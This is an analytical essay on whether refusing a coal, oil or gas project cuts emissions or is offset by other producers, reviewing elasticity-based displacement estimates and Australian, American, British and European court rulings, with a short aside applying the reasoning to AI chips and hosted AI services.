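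BOEM's *Implications of Changes to MarketSim Baseline* (2025) reports that lower demand made up 9.6% of the replacement in a combined oil and gas scenario, and 12.5% if the country electrified quickly. Making all supply and demand 10% larger or smaller hardly changed the results, as one would expect if the ratio of elasticities matters most. BOEM has continued to revise the model, and a September memo documents a switch to a government energy forecast published that April (BOEM, 2026).

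### Which elasticity drives the difference

The worldwide estimates for oil differ mainly because researchers disagree about how strongly supply responds to price compared with demand.

| Source | Supply elasticity ÷ size of demand elasticity | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Erickson and Lazarus, Keystone XL | 0.67 (implied by their result) | 40% |
| Prest and colleagues, average elasticities | 1.27 | 56% |
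| BOEM, elasticities outside the US | 1.87 | 65% |

The displacement rates of BOEM and Prest and colleagues differ because they use different demand elasticities. BOEM's figure of −0.15 comes from a review of industrialising economies, one of the 21 demand studies that Prest and colleagues averaged. If Prest and colleagues had used that figure alone, their displacement rate would have been 74%. BOEM also uses a lower supply elasticity, which lowers the rate. Combined with Prest and colleagues' average demand elasticity, it would give only 46%.

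Differences in supply elasticity probably explain more of the gap with the Keystone XL study than differences in demand elasticity. With the average demand elasticity, Prest and colleagues would have needed a supply elasticity of 0.22 to reach 40%, just below the lowest estimate on their list. With the average supply elasticity, they would have needed a demand elasticity of −0.63, well beyond the largest in magnitude on their list.

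Figures for coal are also sensitive to revision. BOEM's *Interim Market Simulation Model (MarketSim) and the Offshore Environmental Cost Model (OECM)* (2026) cut the elasticity of American coal supply from 4.39 to 2.83, after consultants recalculated it from government supply curves for 14 types of coal, but left the demand elasticities unchanged. With BOEM's demand elasticity for industrial coal, −1.468, the revision lowers the displacement rate from 75% to 66%. This calculation is only illustrative, because power stations burn most of the country's coal and MarketSim handles their demand through the electricity market. It also doesn't describe the coking coal that Rocky Hill would have produced. If steelmakers' demand elasticity were −0.3, the displacement rate would be 90% even with the revised supply elasticity.

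### Producing less or consuming less

Replacement also weakens policies that reduce demand. If Norwegians burn one barrel less, the price falls slightly and people elsewhere burn more. With a supply elasticity of 0.6 and a demand elasticity of −0.4, world consumption falls by 0.6 barrels. If Norway instead produces one barrel less, world consumption falls by 0.4 barrels. The two figures always add up to one in this simple model, so anyone who says that refusing an oil field is useless because others will replace 95% of it should also accept that saving oil is 95% effective. A country that cut both its production and its consumption by one barrel would reduce world consumption by one barrel.

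A policy can be cheaper even if more of its effect is lost to replacement. Suppose giving up a barrel of production costs Norway $20 in lost profit and lowers world consumption by 0.4 barrels, while persuading its residents to use one barrel less costs $60 and lowers world consumption by 0.6 barrels. Reducing world consumption by one barrel then costs $50 through production and $100 through consumption. Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Norway in *Climate policies in a fossil fuel producing country*. They concluded that if Norway wants to act at home and cares about global emissions, it should make most of its cuts by extracting less oil.

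### What market models leave out

Nobody can check a displacement rate directly, because no record connects the closure of a well in New Mexico to a company on another continent pumping more oil as a result. Economists infer the rate from how companies and buyers responded to earlier price changes, but those responses are a poor guide to political decisions. A foreign government might subsidise a replacement mine to create jobs, or a group of exporters might hold back output to keep the price high.

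Long-lived infrastructure is another difficulty for MarketSim, which spreads adjustment smoothly over years, whereas a company either builds a pipeline or doesn't. A company that has built one will usually keep operating it as long as the price covers the running costs, even if it regrets the investment. Refusing a mine could therefore achieve little if a competitor already has spare capacity, and much more if the competitor would have to build a railway and doubts that demand will last.

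The models also treat other governments' decisions as fixed. Asheim, Fæhn and colleagues suggest that rich producers should first announce bans on exploration in places such as the Arctic, then invite other countries to make their own pledges. Suppose refusing a project prevents 43% of its harm once the market has responded. A 20% chance that the refusal persuades another country to refuse an identical project would raise the expected reduction to 52%, while a 20% chance that it leads another country to approve one it would otherwise have refused would lower the reduction to 34%.

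Announcing a supply cut can affect markets before the cut takes place. Hagem and Storrøsten (2019), in *Supply- versus Demand-Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage*, show that a group of countries can delay emissions elsewhere by credibly announcing future limits on its own supply. Producers outside the group who expect less competition and higher prices later have a reason to leave some oil in the ground for now.

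### Chips and AI services

The formula should also work for AI chips and hosted AI services, since suppliers have to manufacture each chip and use computing power for each answer. But displacement may rise over time, rather than fall as it does for oil in MarketSim. When chip factories are full, rival manufacturers can't produce much more at any price. With a supply elasticity of 0.1 and a demand elasticity of −0.4, rivals would replace only 20% of the lost supply. If new factories later raised the supply elasticity to 1.6, rivals would replace 80%.

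This reasoning about replacement applies when a refusal removes chips from the market altogether. If a government denies a chip maker an export licence, the company can still sell the same chips to other buyers, so the total sold worldwide may hardly change even if the refused buyer gets far fewer.

A hosted AI service with idle computers comes close to meeting the second condition for perfect substitution, because it can serve a rival's former customers without raising its price. Once those computers are busy, it has to buy more, raise prices or limit use. Copies of public model weights meet the condition almost exactly, although people who download them still have to pay for computing power.

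The estimates for oil can't be applied to AI models, because one barrel of crude can usually replace another, while AI models differ in ability and safeguards. A regulator would need to know what share of a withdrawn model's users would switch to each rival and what share would use none of them. Competition economists call these figures diversion ratios. Price elasticities are also of limited use for a free service, because its users respond to quality and usage limits instead.

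The regulator would then have to estimate how harmful each rival's service was. Prest and colleagues could look up emissions per barrel for hundreds of oil fields, but the harm from an AI conversation depends on who is asking and whether the safeguards work. Prest and colleagues also recommend updating oil estimates at least every five years, but a five-year-old AI estimate would describe models that few people still used.

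## Australian coal mine rulings that went both ways

Market models suggest that other producers usually replace part of a refused project's output. In the main Australian coal cases, however, judges have tended to treat replacement as all or nothing. For more than a decade they have heard the argument that other producers would supply the coal anyway, and they have disagreed about it.

| Mine and year | Statute | What the court had to decide | Replacement argument |
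|---|---|---|---|
| Wandoan, 2012 | Queensland's mining and environmental protection Acts | What to recommend to state ministers | Accepted |
| Alpha, 2014 | The same two Acts | What to recommend to state ministers | Accepted |
| Alpha appeal, 2016 | The same two Acts | Whether the recommendation and approval were lawful | Finding left in place |
| Rocky Hill, 2019 | New South Wales planning Act | Whether to approve the mine | Rejected |
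| Waratah's Galilee mine, 2022 | The two Queensland Acts and the state's Human Rights Act | What to recommend to state ministers | Rejected |
| Narrabri and Mount Pleasant, 2024 | Federal environment Act | Whether the minister's decision was lawful | No legal error found |

### Wandoan and Alpha

Queensland's Land Court hears objections to proposed mines and advises state ministers, who make the final decision. In 2012 its president, Carmel MacDonald, considered Xstrata's plan for a coal mine at Wandoan, which the environmental group Friends of the Earth opposed. She held that the relevant Acts required her to consider the harm from digging up the coal, not from burning it in overseas power stations. Climate change could still count as part of the public interest. But the court's *Hancock Coal Pty Ltd v Kelly & Ors* (2014) quotes her finding that stopping the mine would not make "any, or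 any substantial, difference" to greenhouse gas levels. The quoted words could mean that other mines would supply the coal instead, or that this mine was too small to matter.

The 2014 case was about Alpha, a mine Hancock Coal wanted to open in Queensland's undeveloped Galilee Basin. It would have exported 30 million tonnes of thermal coal a year to Asian power stations, probably in India or China. P. A. Smith, the court member who heard the case, followed MacDonald on the law but refused to call the emissions negligible. Emissions from the mine and from burning its coal would be 0.16% of the world total, which he considered "real and of concern".

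Two experts told him that other suppliers would replace Alpha's coal. Mr Stanford said Australia had less than 9% of the world's black coal reserves, and that refusing one mine would not raise the price. Mr Offen noted that Indonesia had increased its seaborne supply by 184 million tonnes in four years, about six times Alpha's planned output. He added that a coal-fired power station generally can't switch fuels, and that Indonesian or Indian coal would probably release more carbon dioxide per unit of energy.

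This was good evidence that other mines could replace Alpha's coal, but weaker evidence that they would replace all of it. An existing power station may have to burn coal at almost any price, but a company planning a new one can still choose another fuel. Offen also stressed Alpha's small share of the market, which has no bearing on how much of its output others would replace. (He put that share at 0.006% of world production, though 30 million tonnes out of 5.7 billion is about 0.5%.)

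The objectors barely contested the point. Coast and Country, the main group opposing the mine, had originally argued that refusing it would raise coal prices and push some buyers towards other energy sources. Then its lawyers approached an expert's company, which warned them that his report might not support this argument. After that, the group argued only that nobody could assume other coal would fully replace the mine's output "without further analysis", and although it hired the expert, it didn't ask him for that analysis.

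Smith therefore found that global emissions would not fall if Alpha did not go ahead, and might rise if the replacement coal was dirtier. He thought the problem was the demand for coal-fired electricity, not the supply of coal. But because the effects on groundwater were so uncertain, he advised ministers either to refuse the mine or to make Hancock obtain water licences first. The state's environment minister then issued the environmental permit, according to the law firm Allens.

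### What the appeal court endorsed

Coast and Country asked the Queensland courts for judicial review, in which judges decide whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was right. Its lawyers, quoted in Green Left's *Queensland Court of Appeal rejects challenge to GVK Hancock's Alpha coalmine*, now argued that the law did not allow anyone to disregard the harm from Alpha's coal, or give it "zero weight", on the grounds that other mines might cause similar harm. If the judges had agreed, the evidence about Asian power stations would not have mattered.

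The group lost in 2015 and again in the Court of Appeal in September 2016. Klapper and Rayner report in *Court of Appeal dismisses appeal against Alpha coal mine project* that the appeal judges agreed with the Land Court's narrow reading of the mining Act, which excluded customers' emissions from the harm done by mining operations. The judges also held that Smith's finding on replacement was open to him on the evidence. They did not decide for themselves that power stations would buy the coal elsewhere, or address whether others would replace the coal from the next mine.

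They also left overseas emissions relevant. Miners could still be found in breach of the state's environmental protection laws if somebody showed that burning their exports would increase global emissions, according to The Guardian's *Climate change challenge to Gina Rinehart's Alpha mine dismissed by court* (2016). The challenge to Alpha failed because Smith had found that burning its coal would not increase them.

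The High Court, Australia's highest court, declined to hear a further appeal. The Climate Litigation Database's *Coast and Country Association of Queensland Inc. v. Smith* rightly says that this refusal did not endorse the lower court's reasoning. It also predicted that environmentalists could not expect to persuade Queensland courts to consider whether a mine would raise global emissions, but they succeeded six years later.

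### A definite mine and a hypothetical one

Chief Judge Preston had more freedom in the Rocky Hill case. Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7*, explains that it was a merits appeal, so the court itself decided whether to approve the mine. The planning Act required Preston to consider the mine's likely environmental, social and economic effects, and the public interest.

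The company gave four reasons for approving the mine despite its emissions: cuts elsewhere might offset them, other ways of cutting emissions would be cheaper, other mines would supply the coal if this one did not, and the world needed the coal to make steel. Preston dismissed the first as speculation because the company had not offered to offset anything. On the second, he said his job was to judge this mine, not to design the cheapest climate policy.

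He would not assume anything about replacement without evidence on prices and alternative supplies. The opposing evidence was largely about government policy. India had taxed coal, tightened its pollution rules and planned a large expansion of renewable energy. These policies made it less certain that India would approve a new mine, but they gave little indication of how much more coal existing mines would produce.

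Preston held that replacement by a new foreign mine was neither certain nor inevitable. He set a demanding test, contrasting a "definite development" that would certainly cause harm with a "hypothetical but uncertain alternative". If there were an 80% chance that another mine would replace all of Rocky Hill's coal, the expected displacement rate would be 0.8. Preston's approach would treat that as 0, while Smith's treated strong evidence of replacement as 1. Neither approach would give the expected increase, which would be 4.2 million tonnes for a mine producing 21 million tonnes.

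Rocky Hill's own output was also uncertain. An expert on the mine's royalties told the NSW Land and Environment Court that it might suspend work if coal fell to just below A$133 a tonne, and the lower of two price forecasts was below that level from 2020 to 2025. Preston accepted the expert's analysis of the royalties. Both the mine and its possible replacement were therefore forecasts, though Rocky Hill, which had an application before the court, was clearly the more likely.

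Preston's finding that other Australian mines could meet steelmakers' demand is also hard to reconcile with his statement that refusing Rocky Hill would prevent a "meaningful amount" of emissions. Both can be true only if those mines would not fully replace Rocky Hill's coal, and he made no finding on whether they would.

None of this decided the outcome, because Preston thought the harm to the valley justified refusal by itself, with the emissions as a further reason. He also declined to rule out all new fossil fuel projects. If two mines had similar emissions, he thought it rational to refuse the one that did more damage in other ways. This reasoning would hold even if another mine replaced every tonne of coal, provided the replacement did less damage to the people and land around it.

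The ruling soon influenced other decisions. *Gloucester Resources case* reports that in September 2019 the state's planning commission refused the large Bylong coal mine on similar climate grounds. AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019) says Preston's review of the expert evidence allowed him to dismiss the replacement argument, but that claim is fair only for replacement by new foreign mines.

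### A second mine in the Galilee Basin

The Land Court of Queensland's *Waratah Coal Pty Ltd v Youth Verdict Ltd & Ors (No 6)* (2022) is the closest comparison to Alpha. Waratah Coal also wanted to mine thermal coal in the Galilee Basin and export it to Asia. The same court applied the same two Acts, but its president, Fleur Kingham, advised ministers to refuse the mine. According to Carter Newell's *Queensland Land Court Considers Scope 3 Emissions and Human Rights Impacts* (2022), she rejected the replacement argument, departed from the Wandoan ruling and read the 2016 appeal narrowly. She could do this because the appeal had upheld a finding about Alpha's evidence rather than laid down a rule about coal.

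Kingham also had to apply Queensland's Human Rights Act. *Land Court refuses thermal coal mine on climate change and human rights* (Hanmore, Barker and colleagues, 2022) explains that she found a carbon budget persuasive. A carbon budget is the total amount the world can emit before warming passes a chosen limit. The Queensland Human Rights Commission's *Waratah Coal Pty Ltd v Youth Verdict (No 6) [2022] QLC 21* summarises her reasoning that the mine would be viable only if the world kept buying a lot of coal, and that such a future carried unacceptable risks for Queenslanders.

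Kingham's point turns part of the replacement argument against the miner, because a company that tells a court its customers will want coal for decades is also predicting dangerous warming. Waratah could answer that predicting demand isn't the same as causing it, and that the customers would burn another company's coal anyway. The point therefore doesn't show how much the mine would add to warming, but it makes it harder to present a future of high coal use as a neutral background.

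Like Preston, Kingham had local reasons for refusal. The mine threatened the Bimblebox Nature Refuge, and the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2023) lists that threat as one of three grounds for refusal. She stressed that the case was about this coal mine, not about whether any new coal mines should go ahead. So neither refusal shows how an Australian court would rule on a mine whose only serious fault was its emissions.

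### The federal minister's two reasons

An environmental group, the Environment Council of Central Queensland, next tried federal law. In 2022 it asked the environment minister, Tanya Plibersek, to consider climate change when deciding which protected places and species would be affected by two coal mines in New South Wales, Narrabri and Mount Pleasant. Narrabri's owner wanted to keep mining until 2045 instead of 2031. Mount Pleasant's owner wanted to double the mine's maximum output to 21 million tonnes a year and continue until 2048.

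Plibersek accepted that burning coal worldwide was harming places such as the Great Barrier Reef, and that every tonne added to warming. But the federal Act counts indirect harm only if the project is a "substantial cause" of it, and she found that neither mine was, for two reasons. First, nobody had shown that the mines would increase global emissions, since their customers would probably buy the same amount of coal elsewhere. Second, any increase would be very small. Her department estimated that Mount Pleasant's 535 million tonnes of emissions would warm the planet by about 0.00024°C.

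In *Environment Council of Central Queensland Inc v Minister for the Environment* (2024), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the group's challenge. Chief Justice Mortimer and Justice Colvin said the group had misread the minister's first reason, which they thought was mainly about the many other sources of emissions. They acknowledged that in places she had assumed buyers would turn to other suppliers. But they considered her two reasons independent, so the second could support her decision even if buyers would not turn to other suppliers.

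Justice Horan dealt with replacement more directly. He thought that a minister deciding what a mine will cause may consider what would happen with and without it. Plibersek could therefore consider that the mines would meet demand that others would otherwise have met. But he also said that she couldn't use as her baseline an imagined future in which equivalent projects went ahead instead. It is difficult to see how she could take that demand into account without imagining such a future.

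The objectors had also argued that some low-emission futures were possible only without the mines, because mines running into the 2040s would depend on a lasting export market for coal. Similar reasoning had persuaded Kingham. The federal judges treated the objectors' argument as a disagreement about which evidence to prefer, which was the minister's choice.

The High Court refused to hear an appeal on 8 August 2024, according to CMC's *High Court decides not to hear case from Queensland community group* (2024). The High Court of Australia's *Environment Council of Central Queensland Inc. v Minister for the Environment* (2024) explains that the case was unsuitable for deciding what "substantial cause" means because the Federal Court had not decided that question. A future objector could still argue that a small share of a very large harm is substantial.

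### Why the courts disagreed

Much of the disagreement between the rulings comes from who had the burden of proof. At Rocky Hill the company had to show that other mines would replace its coal, while in the federal case the objectors had to show that the mines would increase emissions. In both cases uncertainty counted against the side with the burden, and whoever has to predict the coal market over decades will probably fail. The burden mattered less at Alpha because only one side offered evidence.

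The courts also disagreed about whether replacement was a question of fact or law. Smith and Horan treated it as a question of fact about what a mine would cause, so each new mine needs new evidence. Coast and Country wanted a legal rule excluding the argument. Preston's principle that unacceptable harm stays unacceptable wherever it happens comes closest to such a rule, but his ruling doesn't bind Queensland courts or the Federal Court.

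The 2016 and 2024 challenges failed because the courts deferred to ministers. Judges reviewing a decision for legal error will uphold a debatable forecast if it is rational and has some evidence behind it, so both outcomes are poor evidence that replacement happens. Deference can't explain why the Land Court accepted the argument for Alpha but rejected it for Waratah, because the court formed its own view in both cases. The more likely explanations are that Waratah's opponents contested the issue, that Queensland had passed a human rights law, and that Kingham read the earlier decisions differently.

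### The drug dealer's defence

Environmental Justice Australia (2024), whose lawyers acted for the objectors in the federal case, called Plibersek's reasoning the "drug-dealers defence". The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks harm is excused just because someone else would cause it anyway.

The drug dealer label describes less well what these courts had to decide. Parliament has banned drug dealing, so a dealer who makes this argument is asking for an exception to the ban. Coal mining is legal with a permit, and a company applying for one has to say what effects its mine will have. Whether other mines would have the same effects anyway is a reasonable part of that answer. The label also assumes that selling coal is wrong, which is what the two sides dispute. It fits best when a court has already weighed a mine's benefits and found its emissions unacceptable, as Preston did.

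The industry replies that its customers have a legitimate need. Hancock told the Land Court that if one Australian mine couldn't supply India, India would buy other coal, perhaps dirtier, rather than leave its people without electricity, and Australia would lose the income. One expert estimated that Alpha would pay Queensland A$204 million a year in royalties. If other mines replaced 95% of its coal, refusing the mine would cost the state A$136 in royalties for each tonne of coal left unburned. If they replaced half, the cost would be A$13.60. The strength of the industry's reply therefore depends on how much of the coal other mines would replace, a share that Smith rounded up to 100%.

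The industry also objects to courts making climate policy. The Energy Policy Institute of Australia (2019) said that the Rocky Hill ruling brought "upheaval" to the country's energy and climate policy. Smith was similarly cautious in 2014, when he wrote that the dangers of climate change were a matter for the international community and the federal government. But when objectors raised those dangers with the federal government, the minister found that the dangers did not count as effects of the two mines under the Act. Mortimer and Colvin upheld her decision, but added that the Act was ill-suited to assessing a threat like climate change.

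## What American, British and European courts require as proof

American and British judges have rejected the displacement argument several times since 2003, usually because nobody had produced evidence for it. They have seldom ruled it out in principle. Most of these cases arose under laws that require officials to assess a project's environmental effects before approving it. A judge can cancel an approval because the assessment was poor, but officials can then do a better assessment and approve the project again.

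### Coal and oil in the American courts

Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), American federal agencies must describe a project's effects and compare them with the effects of doing nothing, but they may still choose the more harmful option. Judges set aside a decision only if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because it contradicts the agency's own evidence.

In an early case, a company wanted to lay 280 miles of new track to the coal mines of Wyoming's Powder River Basin, and argued that power stations would burn the same amount of coal with or without it. In *Mid States Coalition for Progress v. Surface Transportation Board* (2003), the Eighth Circuit called this argument "illogical at best", because the railway was meant to make coal cheaper and easier to get. The court also held that an agency that can foresee the nature of a harm may not ignore that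 harm because its extent is uncertain. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, reconsidered the issues and approved the line again. The same court upheld the second approval in *Olmsted County v. Surface Transportation Board* (Arnold, 2006).

The best-known American ruling on perfect substitution concerned four coal leases in the same basin. The leases would extend the lives of two mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. The Bureau of Land Management accepted that burning this coal would release 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, about 6% of American emissions in 2008. But it said refusing the leases would make no difference, because other mines would supply the same amount. E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* says federal agencies have made this argument repeatedly.

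*WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (Briscoe, 2017) held that the Bureau's assumption that buyers would take just as much coal from other sources was irrational and had no support in the record. The Bureau had written that the replacement coal would be more expensive, but it gave no figures for how much more, for the country's other coal reserves, or for how quickly companies could mine them. It had also relied on a government energy forecast without mentioning the parts that contradicted its assumption. In one of the forecast's scenarios for 2030, coal cost 52% more than expected and Americans used 16% less of it.

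American law formally puts the burden of proof on whoever challenges an agency, and WildEarth Guardians had offered no facts to support its objection when the Bureau published its draft. The Bureau lost anyway, because its decision depended on a claim it had no evidence for. Briscoe did not require the Bureau to run a computer model, and a reasoned estimate might have been enough. But such an estimate would probably have changed the Bureau's conclusion. Even if other mines had replaced 90% of the coal, the leases would still have added 38 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

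The court ordered the Bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in force, and companies were already mining three of the four.

### Oil demand outside the United States

An agency can also run a detailed model that leaves out a crucial part of the market. BOEM, the agency that leases the American seabed, did this when it approved Liberty, a plan to extract about 120 million barrels of oil off Alaska. BOEM estimated that the project would cause 64.6 million tonnes of emissions and that not drilling would cause 89.9 million, about 25 million more, because the replacement oil would come from places with weaker environmental standards.

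Even if other producers replaced every barrel, their oil would have to cause 39% more emissions per barrel than Liberty's for drilling to save 25 million tonnes. Prest and colleagues estimate that emissions per barrel from the Canadian oil sands are only about 25% above the world average. BOEM had also assumed that people in other countries would use the same amount of oil whether or not Liberty went ahead. The elasticities it published in 2023 imply that other producers replace about 65% of lost oil worldwide. If the figure of 89.9 million tonnes is based on full replacement, a 65% rate would reduce it to about 58 million, and drilling would add 6 million tonnes instead of saving 25 million.

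In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt*, Paez (2020) cancelled the approval, partly for this reason and partly because of flaws in the assessment of harm to polar bears. He accepted that BOEM could use a market model and subtract the emissions of replacement oil. But he held that BOEM had to estimate the change in consumption abroad or explain thoroughly why it couldn't. BOEM had replied that the change would be very small and that it lacked reliable data, but it cited no evidence for either point. The objectors had submitted several studies, including Erickson and Lazarus's work on Keystone XL.

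BOEM also asked the court to defer to its expertise. Paez replied that its expertise in managing offshore energy did not extend to the economics of greenhouse gas emissions. Briscoe had been similarly sceptical of deferring to the Bureau of Land Management, because it had borrowed its forecasts from other agencies. She added that the bureau had given too little reasoning for the court to defer to.

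### What Seven County changed

In May 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to trust agencies more. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil from Utah's Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board had estimated, in an assessment of more than 3,600 pages, that the extra oil activity might account for up to 0.8% of American emissions. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the Board had not fully analysed the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

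Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices, held that courts must defer substantially to an agency's choices about how much to analyse, and should accept them if they fall "within a broad zone of reasonableness" (quoted in Farella Braun + Martel, *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision*). He also held that an agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, or that it has no power to regulate. Even if an assessment is deficient, a court should not stop the project unless the agency might have refused it after a better assessment.

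The other three justices reached the same result on a narrower ground. Justice Sotomayor pointed out that railways have to carry any customer's lawful freight, so the Board could not have rejected this railway because of the oil's effects. More of the earlier cases would remain valid under her reasoning. BOEM, for example, had the power to reject Liberty because of its emissions, as Paez noted.

Under Kavanaugh's approach, the 2003 railway case would probably have the opposite result today. The Board regulates neither oil refineries nor power stations, so it could decline to study how much coal the power stations would burn. The coal leases are harder to classify. The Bureau of Land Management decides whether to allow the mining, but other companies burn the coal in plants the Bureau doesn't control. The judges in both the coal and the Liberty cases also relied on regulations about indirect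 effects that the White House withdrew in 2025.

The coal ruling's objection to irrational reasoning is the part most likely to survive. If an agency bases its decision on the claim that other mines would replace every ton, a court still has to decide whether that claim is reasonable. Deference helps an agency that has made a debatable estimate more than one that has made none. An agency may therefore be safer saying nothing about the burning of the coal than defending a lease with a poor substitution argument.

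Challengers who win may also achieve less than before. The Bureau of Land Management argued that it would have issued the coal leases even if it had found a large difference in emissions, but it raised this too late for the court to consider. Under the 2025 ruling, an agency that made the same argument in time would have a good chance of keeping its approval.

Lawyers disagree about how far the change goes. The law firm Fredrikson expects lower courts to differ, since the justices did. The Harvard Law Review's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) criticizes the Court for giving little guidance on which questions belong to judges and which to agencies. NEPA requires a "detailed" statement, and the Court treated the meaning of that word as a question for judges but largely left agencies to decide whether a particular statement is detailed enough.

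### Finch and the effects of burning oil

British law moved in the opposite direction. In *Finch*, decided in June 2024, the UK Supreme Court considered a plan to pump oil in Surrey for 25 years, which the county council had approved without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. The majority held that those emissions were an effect of the project because everyone agreed that somebody would inevitably burn the oil. In the majority's view, it didn't matter that the burning would happen elsewhere, after refining, and outside the developer's control.

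Lord Leggatt, who wrote the majority judgment, also mentioned research suggesting that each barrel left undeveloped in one region reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run, which corresponds to displacement rates of 0.4 to 0.8. The court did not need to choose a figure because it was deciding only whether the emissions belonged in the assessment.

*Finch* left developers with an obvious reply. They could count the emissions from burning their product, then subtract the emissions of whatever it replaced.

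### The Whitehaven coal mine

West Cumbria Mining made this argument in the High Court the following month. In 2022 the government had given it permission for an underground mine at Whitehaven, on England's north-west coast, which would produce about 60 million tonnes of coking coal by 2049. The company said that its coal would replace American coal in British and European steelworks, so total emissions would not rise. After *Finch*, the government accepted that the permission was unlawful and stopped defending it less than a week before the hearing, leaving the company to defend it alone.

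Holgate (2024), in *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities & others*, first separated two effects of mining coal at Whitehaven. The coal would be burned, and an American mine might dig less as a result. The company wanted to combine these effects and conclude that the burning had no significant effect and so didn't need to be assessed. Holgate thought this absurd, because it would also excuse the company from assessing the reduction in American mining on which its argument depended. The assessment had to include both effects.

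But he wrote that if Whitehaven's coal did reduce emissions from American coal, that reduction could potentially be set against the emissions from burning Whitehaven's. The company's difficulty was proving that its coal would have this effect.

British planning inquiries have no formal burden of proof. Holgate nevertheless held that the company had an evidential burden, meaning it had to produce evidence for its own claim. This followed partly from a national policy against approving environmentally unacceptable coal mines unless their benefits clearly outweigh the harm, and partly from the rules on environmental assessment. The public is entitled to see and respond to a developer's evidence, and shouldn't have to assemble the developer's case to criticise it.

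The company had to show that its coal would replace a nearly equal amount of American coal in Britain and Europe, and that nobody else would buy the American coal, so it would stay in the ground.

The first requirement was so strict because burning the coal would cause far more emissions than mining it. Michael Grubb, an expert for the objectors, estimated that burning Whitehaven's coal would release 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The company expected mining it to release 1.85 million tonnes after measures to reduce emissions. If American mines cut production by an amount equal to 99% of Whitehaven's output, burning the remaining 1% would still add 2.2 million tonnes, more than the mining itself.

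The company's later calculation allowed more room for error, because American mines release more greenhouse gas and their coal has to cross the Atlantic. By its figures, total emissions would not rise as long as American production fell by at least 92% of Whitehaven's output. This implies that American coal causes about 9% more emissions per tonne. Holgate observed that even if the calculation was correct, some 55 million tonnes of American coal would have to stay underground until 2049 simply because Whitehaven's was cheaper.

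### Coal left in the ground or sold in Asia

European steelworks might well have switched to Whitehaven coal. The company's market expert, Jim Truman, estimated the mine's costs at about $70 a tonne, against $75 to $165 for American mines. The objectors accepted that some European customers would switch, but disputed how the American mines would respond.

An early report for the company had said there was no proven market for this coal elsewhere and American mines would dig less. By the public inquiry, the company had stopped relying on it. Its new consultants wrote that China was importing more of the same type of American coal and that opportunities in the rest of Asia would grow. An analyst for Friends of the Earth added that about 30% of American coking coal exports had gone to Asia in 2019 and 2020.

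The company answered that many American mines are "swing suppliers", which produce more when demand rises and less when it falls. The minister had accepted this, reasoning that American companies would not dig up coal that nobody needed. Holgate pointed out that, by the same reasoning, the mines would keep producing the coal if Asian steelworks wanted it.

Suppose Whitehaven sells a million tonnes of coal to a European steelworks that used to buy from a West Virginia mine, and the American mine then sells 600,000 tonnes to Asian buyers who would otherwise have gone without. Whitehaven has replaced all of the American mine's sales to the steelworks but prevented only 400,000 tonnes of mining, so the displacement rate for the climate is 0.4.

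(The words "who would otherwise have gone without" matter. Asian demand alone doesn't prove that emissions would rise, because American mines might have supplied Asia and Europe together if Whitehaven had never opened. In that case losing Europe could still lead them to dig less. The company's own figures made full replacement unlikely for another reason: costs ranging from $75 to $165 suggest that American mines could not expand without limit at one price, which is one of the two conditions for perfect substitution.)

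The minister had not dealt with Asian demand. Holgate also could not reconcile the minister's statements about substitution. The minister had found only "the potential for a significant degree of substitution" in one place and a broadly neutral effect on emissions in another, and had said that total emissions would not change materially whether or not substitution was perfect. Partial replacement was not enough on the company's own case, and the company had offered no alternative estimate for the minister to use.

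The judge cancelled the permission. Cornerstone Barristers' *Cumbria Coal Mine Permission Quashed on Four Grounds* (2024) notes that this was the first judgment to apply *Finch*. The judge did not rule on whether Britain should have a new coal mine, and a minister with better evidence could in theory have approved it again.

The objectors had also called as a witness John Ashton, a former British climate diplomat, who said that approving the mine would make it harder to persuade other countries to give up coal. If he was right, a calculation confined to coal markets would leave out part of the harm. Holgate did not decide whether Ashton was right, but held that the minister had to address the point and give lawful reasons.

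### A cheese factory and two oil fields

West Cumbria Mining compared its case with that of a large cheese factory in Ireland. The factory would use 450 million litres of milk a year, about 4.5% of the national total, and objectors wanted the planners to count the emissions from the cows that produced it. The planners found that farmers would produce this milk anyway, and the Irish Supreme Court upheld the approval. In *Finch*, the British justices agreed with that result, though not with all the reasoning.

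The comparison shows how an argument of this kind can succeed. The factory would use milk from existing sources, and the planners had found that it didn't need any new supply. Nobody had evidence on the separate question of whether the factory might eventually encourage farmers to keep more cows. Whitehaven, by contrast, would have added a new source of coal, and nobody had established that an existing source would produce less as a result.

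In January 2025 a Scottish judge, Lord Ericht, applied *Finch* to two larger projects, the Rosebank oil field and the Jackdaw gas field in the North Sea. He ruled that the government's approvals were unlawful because officials had not assessed the emissions from burning the fuel. The developers accepted that the approvals were unlawful but contested the remedy. He let them continue preparing the fields while they sought new approvals, but did not let them extract oil or gas. As after the Whitehaven ruling, the government had to decide again and could still approve or refuse the projects.

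### A country's own share

In European human rights cases about climate change, claimants usually ask a government to do more to address the problem, rather than to refuse one project. In *Urgenda*, a Dutch foundation asked the courts to order the government to cut national emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by 2020. The government replied that the Netherlands caused only a small part of the world's emissions and that other countries had to act too. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2019. It held that every country is responsible for its own share of emissions, even if that share is small or other countries fail to act.

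This answers the claim that a contribution is too small to matter, which Glover distinguished from the claim that somebody else would make it instead. The Dutch government had also made the second claim. It warned that companies might move abroad, and that other countries could use the permits the Netherlands no longer needed under the European Union's cap on industrial emissions. (If the cap is fixed and companies eventually use every permit, the displacement rate is 1.) The appeal court in The Hague had rejected both warnings in 2018. Here too, an official body that relied on displacement had to support it, and the court noted that the government had not substantiated the risk that companies would leave.

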